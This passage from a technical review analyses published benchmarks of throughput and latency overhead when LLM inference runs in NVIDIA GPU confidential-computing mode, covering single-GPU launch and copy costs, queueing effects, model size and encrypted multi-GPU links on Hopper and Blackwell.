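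A fixed cost cannot produce this pattern, but a cost that partly grows with the batch can. For a batch of B requests, the formula becomes

R = (c + kB) / (t + mB)

where k is the time confidential mode adds per request and m is the time each request adds to an unprotected step. As B grows, R approaches k/m instead of zero. If k/m is greater than c/t, the overhead rises with batch size. Lost overlap is a likely source of k, because the CPU work it exposes grows with the batch.

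An H200 test by Yin and Wang helps separate c from k. With vLLM's default asynchronous scheduling, Qwen3.6-27B lost 11% of its throughput in confidential mode. With synchronous scheduling, which leaves no overlap for confidential mode to remove, throughput fell from 3,174 to 3,133 tokens per second, or 1.3%. If 128 requests were in progress, as in their matching B300 test, confidential mode added about 4.6 milliseconds per step with asynchronous scheduling and 0.5 with synchronous scheduling.

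The 0.5 milliseconds is close to the increase of 0.6–0.9 milliseconds that Zhu and colleagues measured on their smaller models with a single request. This suggests that c stays small as the batch grows, and that lost overlap accounts for most of the overhead on a busy Hopper server. The agreement is approximate, since the studies used different models and versions of vLLM, and a 1.3% difference could be noise. Verma and Drean advise planning for about 14% overhead on saturated Hopper servers. If that is an increase in time per token, it equals a 12% loss of throughput, close to Yin and Wang's result with the default schedule.

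Schambach and colleagues measured by far the highest overhead on a single Hopper GPU. With prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, confidential mode increased the time between tokens by 73.9% at a batch size of one and by 35.2% at 64. Part of the reason is that they stored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in 8 bits, half the usual size. This shortened each step, so the same added delay was a larger percentage of it. Short steps don't explain the full 73.9%, though, because an H200 needs at least 1.7 milliseconds to read about 8 GB of weights. Zhu and colleagues found that confidential mode added 0.73 milliseconds for this model on an H200, which would be an increase of only 43% even at that minimum.

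Confidential mode must therefore have added at least 1.2 milliseconds per step in Schambach's single-request test. The test used TensorRT-LLM 0.17.0, which is much older than the version in which Verma and Drean found NVIDIA's fix for blocking copies, so lost overlap is again a plausible cause. Overhead fell as batch size grew, which supports amortization, but the percentages are a poor guide to the overhead on current software.

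The evaluation in *Here is a GIFT* (2026) suggests the opposite. The paper describes a system that tracks which user owns each piece of data on a GPU, so that a compromised serving program cannot leak one user's data to another. On one H100 running Qwen2.5-14B and 32B in vLLM at peak load, the system's confidential version had at most 3.2% lower throughput than an unprotected server and at most 1.7% lower throughput than a confidential server without tracking. If the two worst cases come from the same test, confidential mode itself reduced throughput by about 1.5%.

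The same subtraction gives an overhead of about 4% for OPT models in DistServe, a different serving program that moved some of the KV cache to CPU memory. With speculative decoding, it gives about 9%. Speculative decoding therefore raises the overhead on Hopper too, but by far less than Verma and Drean found on Blackwell.

### A server past its limit

Wang and colleagues, at Mozilla's Anonym, compared Mistral-7B with Qwen3-30B-A3B on a rented Google Cloud machine with one 80 GB H100. They found higher overheads than most other H100 studies, and the overhead was larger for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the bigger model. In their closed-loop tests, the throughput gap was 11.5–20.2% of the protected rate, or 10.3–16.8% of the unprotected rate.

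In their fixed-rate test, requests queued because they arrived far faster than the server could finish them: ten per second for Mistral and five for Qwen, against closed-loop peaks of 1.54 and 1.01. A simple calculation shows how much of the reported delay the queue explains. If n requests arrive at rate λ, the run lasts T seconds and each answer takes g seconds to generate, then the average wait is about

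(T − g) / 2 − n / (2λ)

The first term is a request's average start time, and the second is its average arrival time. Wang and colleagues do not report n, so the predictions in the table assume 1,000 requests. The rates imply answers of about 1,000 tokens.

| | Mistral, unprotected | Mistral, confidential | Qwen, unprotected | Qwen, confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (tokens/s) | 1,459 | 1,239 | 994 | 820 |
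| Reported time to first token | 280 s | 341 s | 395 s | 504 s |
| Predicted from queueing alone | 275 s | 333 s | 393 s | 498 s |
| Generation after the first token | 35.2 s | 40.4 s | 19.9 s | 22.8 s |
| Average requests being generated | 51 | 49 | 20 | 19 |

One assumed number reproduces all four reported times to first token to within about 2%, so those times almost certainly measure waiting in the queue. Generation time gives a better comparison of the models. Confidential mode increased it by nearly the same proportion for both, 14.9% for Mistral and 14.7% for Qwen. The queue made Qwen look worse because its total throughput fell by 17.5%, compared with 15.0% for Mistral.

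Part of that drop in throughput came from the server generating slightly fewer answers at once. The last row of the table shows the average number of answers in progress, calculated by dividing total throughput by the speed of each request. In confidential mode, this average fell by about 4% for Mistral and 6% for Qwen.

In the closed-loop test, the confidential Qwen server saturated earlier than the unprotected one. Its throughput stopped improving at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while the unprotected server reached 0.97 at 32 and 1.01 at 40. Wang and colleagues use this difference to explain the sevenfold gap in median time to first token at 32 requests.

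A median can exaggerate the jump. If slightly under half of the requests have to wait, the median is the short delay of a request that does not wait, but if slightly over half have to wait, it is the long delay of one that does. Two servers with nearly the same capacity could therefore have very different median delays at the same load.

The confidential server may have filled up sooner because it had memory for fewer requests. If confidential mode only made every operation 15% slower, the throughput ceiling would fall, but the curve would flatten at the same number of requests. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reserves an extra 700 MB of GPU memory on a B200. A similar reserve on the H100 would matter more for Qwen than for Mistral, because Qwen's 16-bit weights take up about 60 of the 80 GB and Mistral's take up about 14. Wang and colleagues did not profile memory use, so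 this explanation is a guess.

Some requests may also have slowed down far more than the median request. In a closed-loop test, average latency equals the number of requests in progress divided by throughput. With 40 requests in progress, Qwen's throughput implies that average latency rose by 20% in confidential mode, but median latency rose by only 9.1%. The other possible explanation for this gap is that the throughput figures include idle time at the start or end of each trial.

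Mistral's time to first token was 19–23% lower in confidential mode at 32 and 48 requests, even though throughput was also lower. Encryption is unlikely to have caused this improvement, which is another reason to treat the metric cautiously. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15–25% more capacity for a similar server and then testing it with real traffic. That advice follows from their throughput results, not the distorted waiting times.

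### Does a larger model lose less?

Several studies report that the overhead of confidential inference falls as models get larger. Biderman and colleagues measured slowdowns of about 28.5% for a 3B model and 4.6% for an 8B model at batch sizes of 4 to 16. Averaged over all batch sizes, the 3B model lost 22% of its request throughput and the 32B model lost 0.3%. They conclude that the overhead is negligible above 10 billion parameters, but they tested no model between 8B and 32B. Zhu and colleagues' 14B model lost 4.6–6.2% with a single request.

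The overhead in the Stanford tests falls much faster than c/t predicts. The 32B model is about eleven times the size of the 3B one, but its loss is some seventy times smaller. Launches that overlap with GPU work could explain this, because a step then takes roughly as long as the slower processor:

step time ≈ max(CPU time, GPU time)

Confidential mode increases only the CPU time, so c shrinks for larger models, and the overhead can drop sharply once GPU time exceeds CPU time.

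Verma and Drean report overheads of 8% for an 8B Llama model and 1% for a 70B one on a single H200. These figures add little to this evidence, because Verma and Drean don't describe their set-up and the figures are close to the full-server losses of 7.55% and 0.63% that Zhu and colleagues had already published for the same model sizes on the same type of GPU. A 70B model also has to be compressed to run on one H200, so the comparison may again depend on how slowly the compressed version runs.

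Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict the trend, because their 30B model lost more throughput than their 7B one. Much of the confusion comes from using one number for model size when three quantities matter:

- **Total size** is the number of parameters the GPU has to store. It determines how much memory remains for the KV cache and therefore how many requests can run together.
- **Active size** is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. It largely determines the amount of arithmetic.
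- **Time per step** depends on both, as well as on the batch, the number format and the software. It is the t in the formula.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 3 billion parameters per token, while Mistral uses all 7 billion of its parameters. Qwen may therefore have shorter steps, even though it is the larger model. Wang and colleagues do not measure steps directly, but their per-request speeds imply about 20 milliseconds per token for Qwen and 35 for Mistral. Qwen's smaller number of active parameters is only one possible reason for the difference, because Qwen was also generating fewer answers at once. In a batch, different requests use different experts, so the GPU may have to read far more than 3 billion parameters in each step.

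Yin and Wang's B300 results allow a cleaner comparison because their models have similar total sizes. The times below assume 128 requests in progress for all four models, though Yin and Wang state that number only for Gemma-4-31B.

| Model | Active parameters | Throughput loss | Unprotected step | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 13.0% | 39 ms | 5.8 ms |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 14.2% | 54 ms | 9.0 ms |
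| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 3B | 24.7% | 24 ms | 7.9 ms |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | about 4B | 27.6% | 23 ms | 8.8 ms |

The mixture-of-experts models lost about twice as much in percentage terms, but the added time was similar. Yin and Wang attribute the larger percentage loss to extra CPU-GPU traffic from routing tokens to experts. The Gemma results give little support for this explanation, since protection added slightly less time per step to the mixture-of-experts model than to the dense one. The mixture-of-experts model's unprotected steps were less than half as long, which is enough to explain its larger percentage loss. For the Qwen pair, extra traffic could account for about 2 milliseconds, but single runs cannot establish a difference that small.

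## Models split across several GPUs

A model that is too large or too slow for one GPU is split across several, which exchange intermediate results many times per token. This traffic travels over NVLink, not through the bounce buffer, and adds overhead on top of the launch and copy delays that a single GPU already has. Published results on eight Blackwell GPUs range from no measurable loss of decoding speed to a loss of more than half.

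### What the GPUs exchange

| Method | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs exchange during inference | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, which an all-reduce sums | Usually twice per layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each mixture-of-experts layer | Tokens, which travel to their experts and back (an all-to-all) | Twice per such layer |
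| Pipeline parallelism | Several consecutive layers | The output of the last of those layers | Once per handover to the next GPU |
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model | Nothing, since each copy serves different requests | Never |

Large servers often mix these methods, for example by using data parallelism for the attention layers and expert parallelism for the rest.

Tensor parallelism needs by far the most coordination. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, describes a 92-layer Qwen model, which would need about 184 all-reduces per pass.

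GPUs exchange more data at a time during prefill than during decoding. Suppose a model passes 8,192 numbers per token from layer to layer, at two bytes each. A decoding step for 32 requests exchanges half a megabyte at a time, which takes under a microsecond at 700 GB/s, so any fixed delay per exchange matters far more than bandwidth. Prefill of an 8,192-token prompt exchanges 128 MB at a time, so bandwidth matters more.

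In the common ring method, N GPUs sum S bytes by passing pieces around a circle. Each GPU sends

2 × (N − 1) / N × S

bytes in 2(N − 1) steps. With four GPUs that is 1.5S in 6 steps, and with eight it is 1.75S in 14 steps. Doubling the number of GPUs therefore adds little traffic per GPU but more than doubles the number of steps.

### Plaintext links on Hopper, encrypted links on Blackwell

Hopper's links carry plaintext within one customer's group of eight GPUs, while Blackwell encrypts them so that several customers can share the switches.

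Encryption rules out a faster kind of all-reduce. With NVLink multicast, each GPU sends its data to the switch about once, and the switch adds the numbers and sends the total to every GPU. Verma and Drean explain that a Blackwell switch lies outside the trusted boundary and cannot read the numbers, so it cannot add them. The GPUs have to do the addition themselves, using methods such as the ring.

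Verma and Drean present this as a difference between the generations and say it helps explain why multi-GPU overhead is lower on Hopper. NVIDIA's documents contradict them. The August 2025 release notes list the six multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, and according to the later operations guide, they return an error there. Verma and Drean used a newer driver, which may have lifted the restriction, but they report no direct test of multicast on Hopper.

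According to the release notes, Hopper's confidential mode also does not support CUDA's interprocess communication, which lets separate programs share GPU memory, and NCCL is the only communication library it supports. Serving programs often have their own all-reduce for small messages that relies on this sharing. A Hopper server may have to use NCCL instead, which could slow these messages and account for some of its overhead. Asad and Grunseid confirmed that SGLang's own all-reduce still works on a confidential B200 server.

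NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, which extends the encrypted group well beyond one server.

### How fast the links run

Asad and Grunseid tested the links between four B200s.

| Test | Unprotected | Confidential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way copies by the copy engines | 9,170–9,292 GB/s | 8,070–8,278 GB/s | 11–12% lower |
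| One-way copies by the GPU cores | 8,591–9,388 GB/s | 7,017–7,693 GB/s | 18% lower |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% lower |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% lower |
| Delay of a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The paper reports a 10% loss for both the all-reduce and the all-to-all, but its raw figures give 16% and 13%. Asad and Grunseid say these operations lose less than plain copies because pipelining hides some of the overhead. In the raw figures, however, the operations lose more than copies by the copy engines and less than copies by the GPU cores. NCCL runs its operations on the GPU cores, so one would expect roughly this result even if pipelining hid none of the overhead.

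The copy speeds are too high for a single link and are probably totals over all twelve pairings of the four GPUs. Each pairing would then run at about 770 GB/s unprotected and 680 GB/s in confidential mode. The all-reduce speeds are much lower, perhaps because they are averages over many message sizes. If so, the 16% loss combines lower bandwidth with a fixed delay on small messages.

Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s in one confidential VM. They didn't run the test without protection, so the overhead can't be calculated from this figure, and the difference from the B200 results could come from the test method. The encrypted links were about 45 times as fast as the path between CPU and GPU. They also found that with NVLink disabled, NCCL fell back to an ordinary network protocol at about 10 MB/s, so a configuration mistake could slow transfers far more than encryption does.

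### Encryption, set-up or lost multicast

Verma and Drean compared Blackwell with Hopper and found much the same fixed delay on both, although Hopper does not encrypt the links.

| | B300, encrypted links | H200, plaintext links |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay per exchange, up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |
| Bandwidth kept on large transfers | 89% | 94% |

This is good evidence that link encryption does not cause most of the fixed delay. Hopper lost 6% of its bandwidth without link encryption, and Blackwell lost 11% with it. If the two GPUs are otherwise comparable, encryption explains perhaps half of Blackwell's loss.

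Verma and Drean conclude that the GPU's secure firmware does some set-up for each exchange, and they expect this to be hard to fix in software. Their measurements show a fixed delay but do not identify its source. The delay is about as long as the 12 µs that confidential mode adds to an ordinary kernel launch on a B200 and the 11 µs it adds to a short write between GPUs. A test in which the CPU starts each exchange separately includes a launch every time, so the delay may be mostly launch overhead.

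The two explanations predict different overheads for a server that replays a whole decoding step as a CUDA graph. If firmware delays every exchange, the graph won't reduce the delay. On an ordinary eight-GPU B300 server, LMSYS decoded its 92-layer model at 346 tokens per second for one user, with speculative decoding yielding 3.3 tokens per pass, so each pass took about 9.5 milliseconds. If firmware added 10–15 µs to each of the 184 all-reduces in a pass, the pass would take 19–29% longer.

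Asad and Grunseid measured no such slowdown for MiniMax-M2.7 in a patched version of SGLang. With one request on eight B200s, the server produced 172.7 tokens per second unprotected and 176.7 in confidential mode. Each step took about 5.8 milliseconds. Even a model with only 40 layers would need 80 all-reduces per step, and an extra 10 µs for each would make the step 14% longer. Noise in single runs is about two percentage points, too little to hide that increase. The fixed delay therefore does not apply to every exchange inside a CUDA graph, at least with SGLang's own all-reduce, and launch cost better explains most of the delay.

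Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining multi-GPU overhead to encryption. They report that GPU utilization is higher in confidential mode when throughput is lower, and infer that the GPU is busy encrypting. But utilization usually measures how much of the time a kernel is running, and a kernel waiting for data from another GPU counts as running. High utilization rules out long gaps between kernels, but it doesn't show whether the overhead comes from encryption, slower exchanges or lost multicast.

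No published test isolates the effect of losing multicast, and the main benchmarks may leave it out. In its test of Qwen3.5-397B on B300s, NVIDIA ran the unprotected baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory option. NCCL's new programming interface, which includes a multicast mode, needs symmetric memory, according to a separate NVIDIA post. The baseline may therefore have used little multicast, in which case the reported losses of 1.0–7.5% exclude most of the effect. Asad and Grunseid likewise used the same all-reduce method in both modes.

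Missing multicast can also slow inference indirectly, because serving programs may then disable some fused kernels that combine an all-reduce with the normalization step that follows it. NVIDIA's SGLang patch keeps one such kernel working by giving it ordinary shared GPU memory. On an ordinary server, LMSYS gained more than 10% end to end from a similar kernel, so losing one could reduce performance as much as encrypting the links does. Running an unprotected Blackwell server with multicast on and then off would measure the direct effect of losing multicast without a confidential VM.

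### MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, which uses about 6 billion parameters per token, in a patched version of SGLang. They split the model across eight GPUs with tensor parallelism. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 14.4% for 256-token answers and by about 3% for 2,048-token answers.

They explain this by the all-reduces in prefill, which move a lot of encrypted data. Longer answers spread that cost over more decoding. This can be checked by converting throughput into the time the server needs for a batch of requests:

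time = number of requests × answer length / throughput

| Prompt and answer length | Requests | Throughput loss | Added time for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 256 | 32 | 14.4% | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 and 512 | 32 | 10.1% | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 and 1,024 | 32 | 7.0% | 1.0 s |
| 1,024 and 2,048 (medians) | 32 | 2.8–3.6% | 0.7–0.9 s |
| 4,096 and 1,024 | 32 | 3.9% | 0.5 s |
| 32,768 and 2,048 | 16 | −0.4% | −0.1 s |

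The added time hardly changes with the length of the answer, so decoding adds very little and most of the overhead arises once per request. This supports part of the explanation.

The added time doesn't grow with prompt length either. Sixteen prompts of 32,768 tokens contain sixteen times as many tokens as 32 prompts of 1,024. If encrypting prefill traffic caused the 0.8 seconds added to the shorter prompts, it should have added about 13 seconds to the longer ones, but they showed no measurable increase. So the amount of encrypted data cannot be the main cause.

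A fixed amount of work for each new request fits better. An extra 0.8 seconds for 32 requests is 25 milliseconds each. In eight-GPU mode a launch takes about 31 µs, so around 900 launches per request would account for the delay. Prefill could plausibly need that many if CUDA graphs cover only part of it, and a very long prompt would give the GPU enough work to hide the launch time. This is a guess, because Asad and Grunseid did not count launches in this test.

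The loss also rises with load. With 2,048-token answers, it was near zero for one to eight requests, 3.4% for 16 and 5.4% for both 64 and 128. More requests increase traffic between the GPUs, but also lead to more new prompts interrupting the decoding of others, and this test does not separate these effects.

### Kimi K2.6 on unpatched vLLM

Verma and Drean found a much larger overhead for Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI. They ran it with tensor parallelism across eight B300 GPUs, using a version of vLLM that had not been modified for confidential mode.

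| Load | Increase in time per output token | Throughput kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request, short prompts | 118% | 52% |
| 4 requests, short prompts | 99% | 52% |
| 16 requests, long prompts | 69% | 63% |
| 32 requests, long prompts | 49% | 70% |

Here the overhead falls as load rises, the opposite of the MiniMax result. This suggests a large fixed delay in each decoding step. But load and prompt length change together in the table, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

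Software is the most likely reason for the gap between the two models. Load cannot explain it, because with a single request Kimi's time per token more than doubled while MiniMax showed no loss. Answer length affects MiniMax's throughput, which includes prefill, but has little effect on Kimi's time per output token, which excludes it. The remaining differences are the model, the GPU and the serving program. The vLLM server probably had both of the problems that slow a single GPU: a blocking copy at every step and a graph split into many pieces. Blackwell's multi-GPU mode has slower launches, which would increase the delay from the split graph.

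In other tests, Verma and Drean report that the overhead for large models can be as low as 1% in TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA has adapted for confidential mode. A TP8 server needs much the same exchanges between GPUs whichever program runs it, so the encrypted links alone cannot account for an increase of 118%. The Kimi figures show that unpatched vLLM can have a high overhead, but they are a poor estimate of the overhead from encrypted links.

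### How many GPUs to use

Both studies recommend splitting a model across no more GPUs than it needs. For Kimi, Verma and Drean compared four GPUs with eight.

| Load | Speed kept with TP4 | Speed kept with TP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request | 59% | 46% |
| 4 requests | 64% | 43% |
| 128 requests | 73% | 68% |

A wider split still needs about two all-reduces per layer, although the paper says it needs more exchanges per token. Each all-reduce does involve more GPUs. Each GPU also has less work between all-reduces, so the same delay is a larger share of the step.

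These percentages don't show which set-up is faster, because eight unprotected GPUs normally decode faster than four. In confidential mode with a single request, four GPUs are faster than eight only if doubling the GPUs speeds up the unprotected server by less than 28% (0.59 / 0.46 = 1.28). At 128 requests, the threshold is about 7%. Verma and Drean do not publish the absolute speeds needed to check this.

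Asad and Grunseid do publish them for MiniMax. With 32 requests and 2,048-token answers, the median loss was 1.5% on four GPUs, about half the loss on eight. The four confidential GPUs produced 2,420 tokens per second, 96–97% of what eight produced. Two four-GPU copies of the model, each serving 32 requests, would produce about 4,840 tokens per second, 23% more than the 3,943 that one eight-GPU copy produced when serving 64 requests.

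Most of that gain is unrelated to encryption, since the same calculation gives two copies an 18% advantage without protection. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight did not reduce the loss for short answers either. At 256 tokens, the loss was about 15% on four GPUs and 14.4% on eight, which is hard to reconcile with Asad and Grunseid's view that overhead depends on how many GPUs share each all-reduce. Two copies are still the better choice for this model if each fits on four GPUs with enough room for its KV cache.

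### Expert parallelism or tensor parallelism

Asad and Grunseid also advise using expert and data parallelism instead of tensor parallelism, especially for long prompts. They base this on two runs with 32 requests and 256-token answers. The added times below use the same conversion as before.

| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across two GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
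| 4k | 9.0% (0.7 s) | 11.1% (1.2 s) |
| 8k | 12.6% (1.3 s) | 8.3% (1.1 s) |
| 16k | 11.4% (1.5 s) | 2.2% (0.5 s) |
| 32k | 14.5% (3.1 s) | 1.9% (0.8 s) |

They attribute the opposite trends to the all-reduces in attention, which carry more data as prompts grow. This explanation has some support, since the added time rose fourfold for MiniMax and did not rise for Qwen.

The comparison between MiniMax and Qwen is too uneven to settle the question. MiniMax ran on four GPUs with 4-bit weights, while Qwen ran on eight with 8-bit weights and uses almost three times as many parameters per token. Qwen also took more than twice as long to process the batch at 32k, which lowers its percentage loss regardless of the method. Both runs used expert parallelism for the experts, so the comparison covers only two ways of handling attention.

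Asad and Grunseid's own TP8 test is evidence against the trend. It split MiniMax's attention across eight GPUs instead of two and showed no measurable loss with 32,768-token prompts. However, it also had fewer requests and longer answers, and it used overlap scheduling and piecewise CUDA graphs, which were off in the two comparison runs. The rising loss in the two-GPU split may therefore depend on those settings as much as on tensor parallelism.

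Expert parallelism could still suit encrypted links. Verma and Drean point out that multicast does little for all-to-all exchanges, so expert parallelism loses little without it. The all-to-all also lost slightly less bandwidth than the all-reduce in the B200 link tests. But sending tokens to experts takes many small messages, and Asad and Grunseid say that the fourfold delay on short writes hurts this traffic most. A fair test would run one model on the same GPUs with each method of splitting it, with confidential computing on and off.

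Pipeline parallelism should have the lowest communication overhead, because eight GPUs need only seven handovers per pass. Asad and Grunseid say it has essentially no overhead in confidential mode, but they publish no measurements of it. It also speeds up a single request less, because each token must still pass through the GPUs one after another.

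## Whether overhead is near zero on Blackwell, and whether it has narrowed

In its technical brief on Blackwell, NVIDIA claims that confidential mode has "nearly identical throughput" to unencrypted mode, but Verma and Drean point out that the brief gives no measurements to support this. In its 2026 post, NVIDIA reported a benchmark result of "up to 98%" of an unprotected system's performance, though the post's subtitle omits "up to".

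For the claim to hold generally, and to keep holding, four things would have to be true:

- GPUs compute as fast in confidential mode as outside it.
- The remaining costs at the boundary are small when a server handles realistic requests.
- Ordinary serving software achieves this without special patches.
- Newer hardware brings the overhead down.

Measurements on Blackwell support the point about computation and show that servers with adapted software lose a few percent of their speed. With ordinary software, losses in mid-2026 were usually much larger, and faster GPUs lost a larger share of their speed than slower ones.

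### Computation and GPU memory

In Yin and Wang's tests, large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at 99.8% of their unprotected speed. The only sign of a slowdown inside the GPU came from their memory test, where bandwidth on a 1 GiB block fell from 3,156 to 2,879 GB/s, or 91.2% of the unprotected rate. If the slowdown is real, it would matter when decoding for a few users, which consists largely of reading weights from memory.

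The test probably didn't measure the memory's full speed, though, because it reached less than half of the roughly 8,000 GB/s that a B300's memory can deliver. At the measured rates, one pass over 1 GiB takes about 340 µs without confidential mode and 373 µs with it. The extra 33 µs lies between the 19 µs and 41 µs that confidential mode added per kernel launch in Verma and Drean's two B300 tests, so slower launches could account for the whole drop.

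A serving result supports this. A 72-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights has to read about 36 GB for each decoding step, so its speed with a single request depends heavily on memory. Asad and Grunseid ran such a model on a patched B200 server, which uses the same type of memory, and throughput stayed within 0.6% of the unprotected rate. The losses come from time the GPU spends waiting, and computation on these GPUs is unaffected as far as anyone has measured.

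### NVIDIA's serving benchmark

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, on a B300 server. It ran the model in SGLang with 8-bit weights and 1,024-token answers.

| Concurrent requests | Throughput loss, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput loss, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
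| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Average | 4.9% | 2.8% |

The median time per token rose by similar amounts, on average 5.1% with short prompts and 2.9% with long ones. (NVIDIA prints these changes with a minus sign, which would normally mean that tokens arrived faster. The throughput losses show that it means worse performance.)

Throughput fell by an average of 3.9% across all fourteen results, which is good for a large model under a wide range of loads.

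With short prompts, the loss rose from 2.0% at four requests to 7.5% at 128. NVIDIA attributes most inference overhead to the delay in submitting work to the GPU and says that smaller units of work suffer more. By that explanation, the loss should shrink as requests increase, because a decoding step for 128 requests contains more work than a step for four. The loss for MiniMax-M2.7 also grew with load on a patched eight-GPU server. Some of the remaining overhead on patched servers therefore seems to grow with the number of requests.

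**NVIDIA's table omits time to first token.** NVIDIA lists the median among the metrics it collected and mentions it when introducing the table, but the table gives only throughput and time per token. Time to first token can't be calculated from those two because the differences between them are mostly noise. At 32 requests with short prompts, for example, time per token rose by 7.8%, more than the 6.7% increase in total run time implied by the throughput loss.

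The omission matters because this delay can grow more than throughput falls. In Asad and Grunseid's B200 tests of Nemotron-3-Super-120B, with CUDA graphs for both prefill and decode, throughput fell by 2.5–3.2%, while time to first token rose by 4–10%, including a rise from 625 to 689 milliseconds at 32 requests. Few users would notice an extra 64 milliseconds, but a service with a strict limit on response time would have to allow for it.

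**The unprotected baseline may not be the fastest one.** NVIDIA left SGLang's symmetric-memory option off on the unprotected server, so the measured overhead excludes the effect of losing multicast. An operator comparing real deployments would turn the option on wherever it helped. If it made the unprotected server 5% faster, the average loss with short prompts would rise from 4.9% to 9.4%. The 5% is an illustration, because NVIDIA did not publish a run with the option on.

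NVIDIA also gives percentages without the raw rates, and does not state how many GPUs the model used or how it was split between them. The weights alone take up nearly 400 GB, so the model needed at least two GPUs.

In a test outside NVIDIA, Asad and Grunseid ran the same model with 8-bit weights on eight B200s. With 32 requests and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, they measured a loss of 8.3%, compared with NVIDIA's 1.0%. Their test used answers of 256 tokens, a quarter of the length of NVIDIA's. Confidential mode added about 1.1 seconds to a batch that took 12 seconds without it. With answers as long as NVIDIA's, the batch would take at most four times as long, so the same 1.1 seconds would be a loss of at least 2.2%. That is close to NVIDIA's results of 2.8% at 16 requests and 2.3% at 64.

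Answer length can therefore explain much of the difference, although the two tests also used different GPUs and settings. Asad and Grunseid describe NVIDIA's results as independently confirming their own low figures. The two teams measured separately, but both used NVIDIA's patches for SGLang, so their agreement shows how well those patches work but provides little evidence about other software.

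### What ordinary software achieves

On its product page, NVIDIA promises that customers can move any model into a protected environment "without code changes". CUDA programs do run unmodified in confidential mode, but NVIDIA's claim of near-native speed is based on a benchmark that added one patch to SGLang and another to the kernel library FlashInfer. NVIDIA also tells readers to use a particular configuration for CPU power and for assigning virtual processors to physical cores.

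Verma and Drean tested the effect of software by running Gemma 4 31B on a single B300 with unmodified vLLM and with versions of SGLang and TensorRT-LLM that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode. They also compared serving programs on the larger Kimi K2.6. Across their Blackwell tests, confidential mode increased time per token by as little as 1% with adapted software. With unmodified vLLM, the increase was about 30% when the GPUs were busy and more than 100% at low concurrency. The tests all used the same type of GPU, so the range is not due to differences in hardware.

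Each percentage is relative to that program's own speed without protection, so an operator choosing between programs needs their absolute speeds in confidential mode. Suppose one program produces 1,000 tokens per second without protection and loses 1% in confidential mode, while another produces 1,400 and loses 25%. The second is still faster in confidential mode, at 1,050 tokens per second to 990.

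Verma and Drean do publish absolute speeds for Gemma in vLLM, with eight concurrent requests:

| Prompt and answer length | Unprotected (tokens/s) | Confidential (tokens/s) | Loss | Unprotected time per step | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 128 | 569.3 | 444.1 | 22% | 14.1 ms | 4.0 ms |
| 8,192 and 512 | 272.4 | 242.4 | 11% | 29.4 ms | 3.6 ms |

(The times are the number of requests divided by throughput, so they include a share of prefill.)

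Confidential mode adds nearly the same time to both workloads, so the longer one loses half as much in percentage terms. The Hopper studies found the same pattern, but with a much smaller fixed overhead. Zhu and colleagues measured less than a millisecond of added time per token for smaller models on Hopper.

Yin and Wang's B300 tests cover a wider range of workloads on one GPU, mostly with vLLM's default settings.

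| Workload | Unprotected (tokens/s) | Confidential (tokens/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, request rate capped | 1,193 | 1,180 | 1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 | 2,873 | 13% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2,357 | 2,022 | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mixture of experts | 5,282 | 3,981 | 25% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, mixture of experts | 5,583 | 4,040 | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 8k prompts, 1k answers | – | – | 36–41% |
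| GLM-4.7-Flash, speculative decoding | – | – | 23–59% |

(The last two losses are conversions from slowdown factors of 1.56–1.69 and 1.30–2.42.)

Only the capped test comes close to NVIDIA's claim, and the cap hides most of the loss. The DeepSeek result suggests that long prompts don't reliably keep overhead down. Its prompts were about as long as those in NVIDIA's second set of tests, but its loss was more than ten times their 2.8% average.

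Yin and Wang conclude that no single percentage describes the overhead, because the loss depends on how often a workload transfers data between CPU and GPU and how much it transfers. The loss also depends on the software, since changing vLLM's schedule alone recovered more than half of the speed Qwen3.6-27B had lost.

Asad and Grunseid mention figures of 40–87% at high concurrency from other developers working on the same blocking-copy problem, but they do not state whether these are losses in throughput or increases in latency. As released versions of serving programs adopt the fix, their performance should move closer to the patched results. Figures from unpatched servers therefore go out of date quickly, and buyers should check which version was tested before applying them to a new deployment.

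### Why a faster GPU can lose a larger share

If confidential mode adds a fixed time c to a step that takes time t, and a new GPU runs the unprotected step s times as fast, the loss in throughput becomes

L = c / (t/s + c)

If confidential mode adds 3 milliseconds to a 27-millisecond step, throughput falls by 10%. On a GPU three times as fast, the step takes 9 milliseconds, and the same 3 milliseconds reduces throughput by 25%. The confidential server is still 2.5 times as fast as before, because each step takes 12 milliseconds instead of 30, but an unprotected server would be three times as fast.

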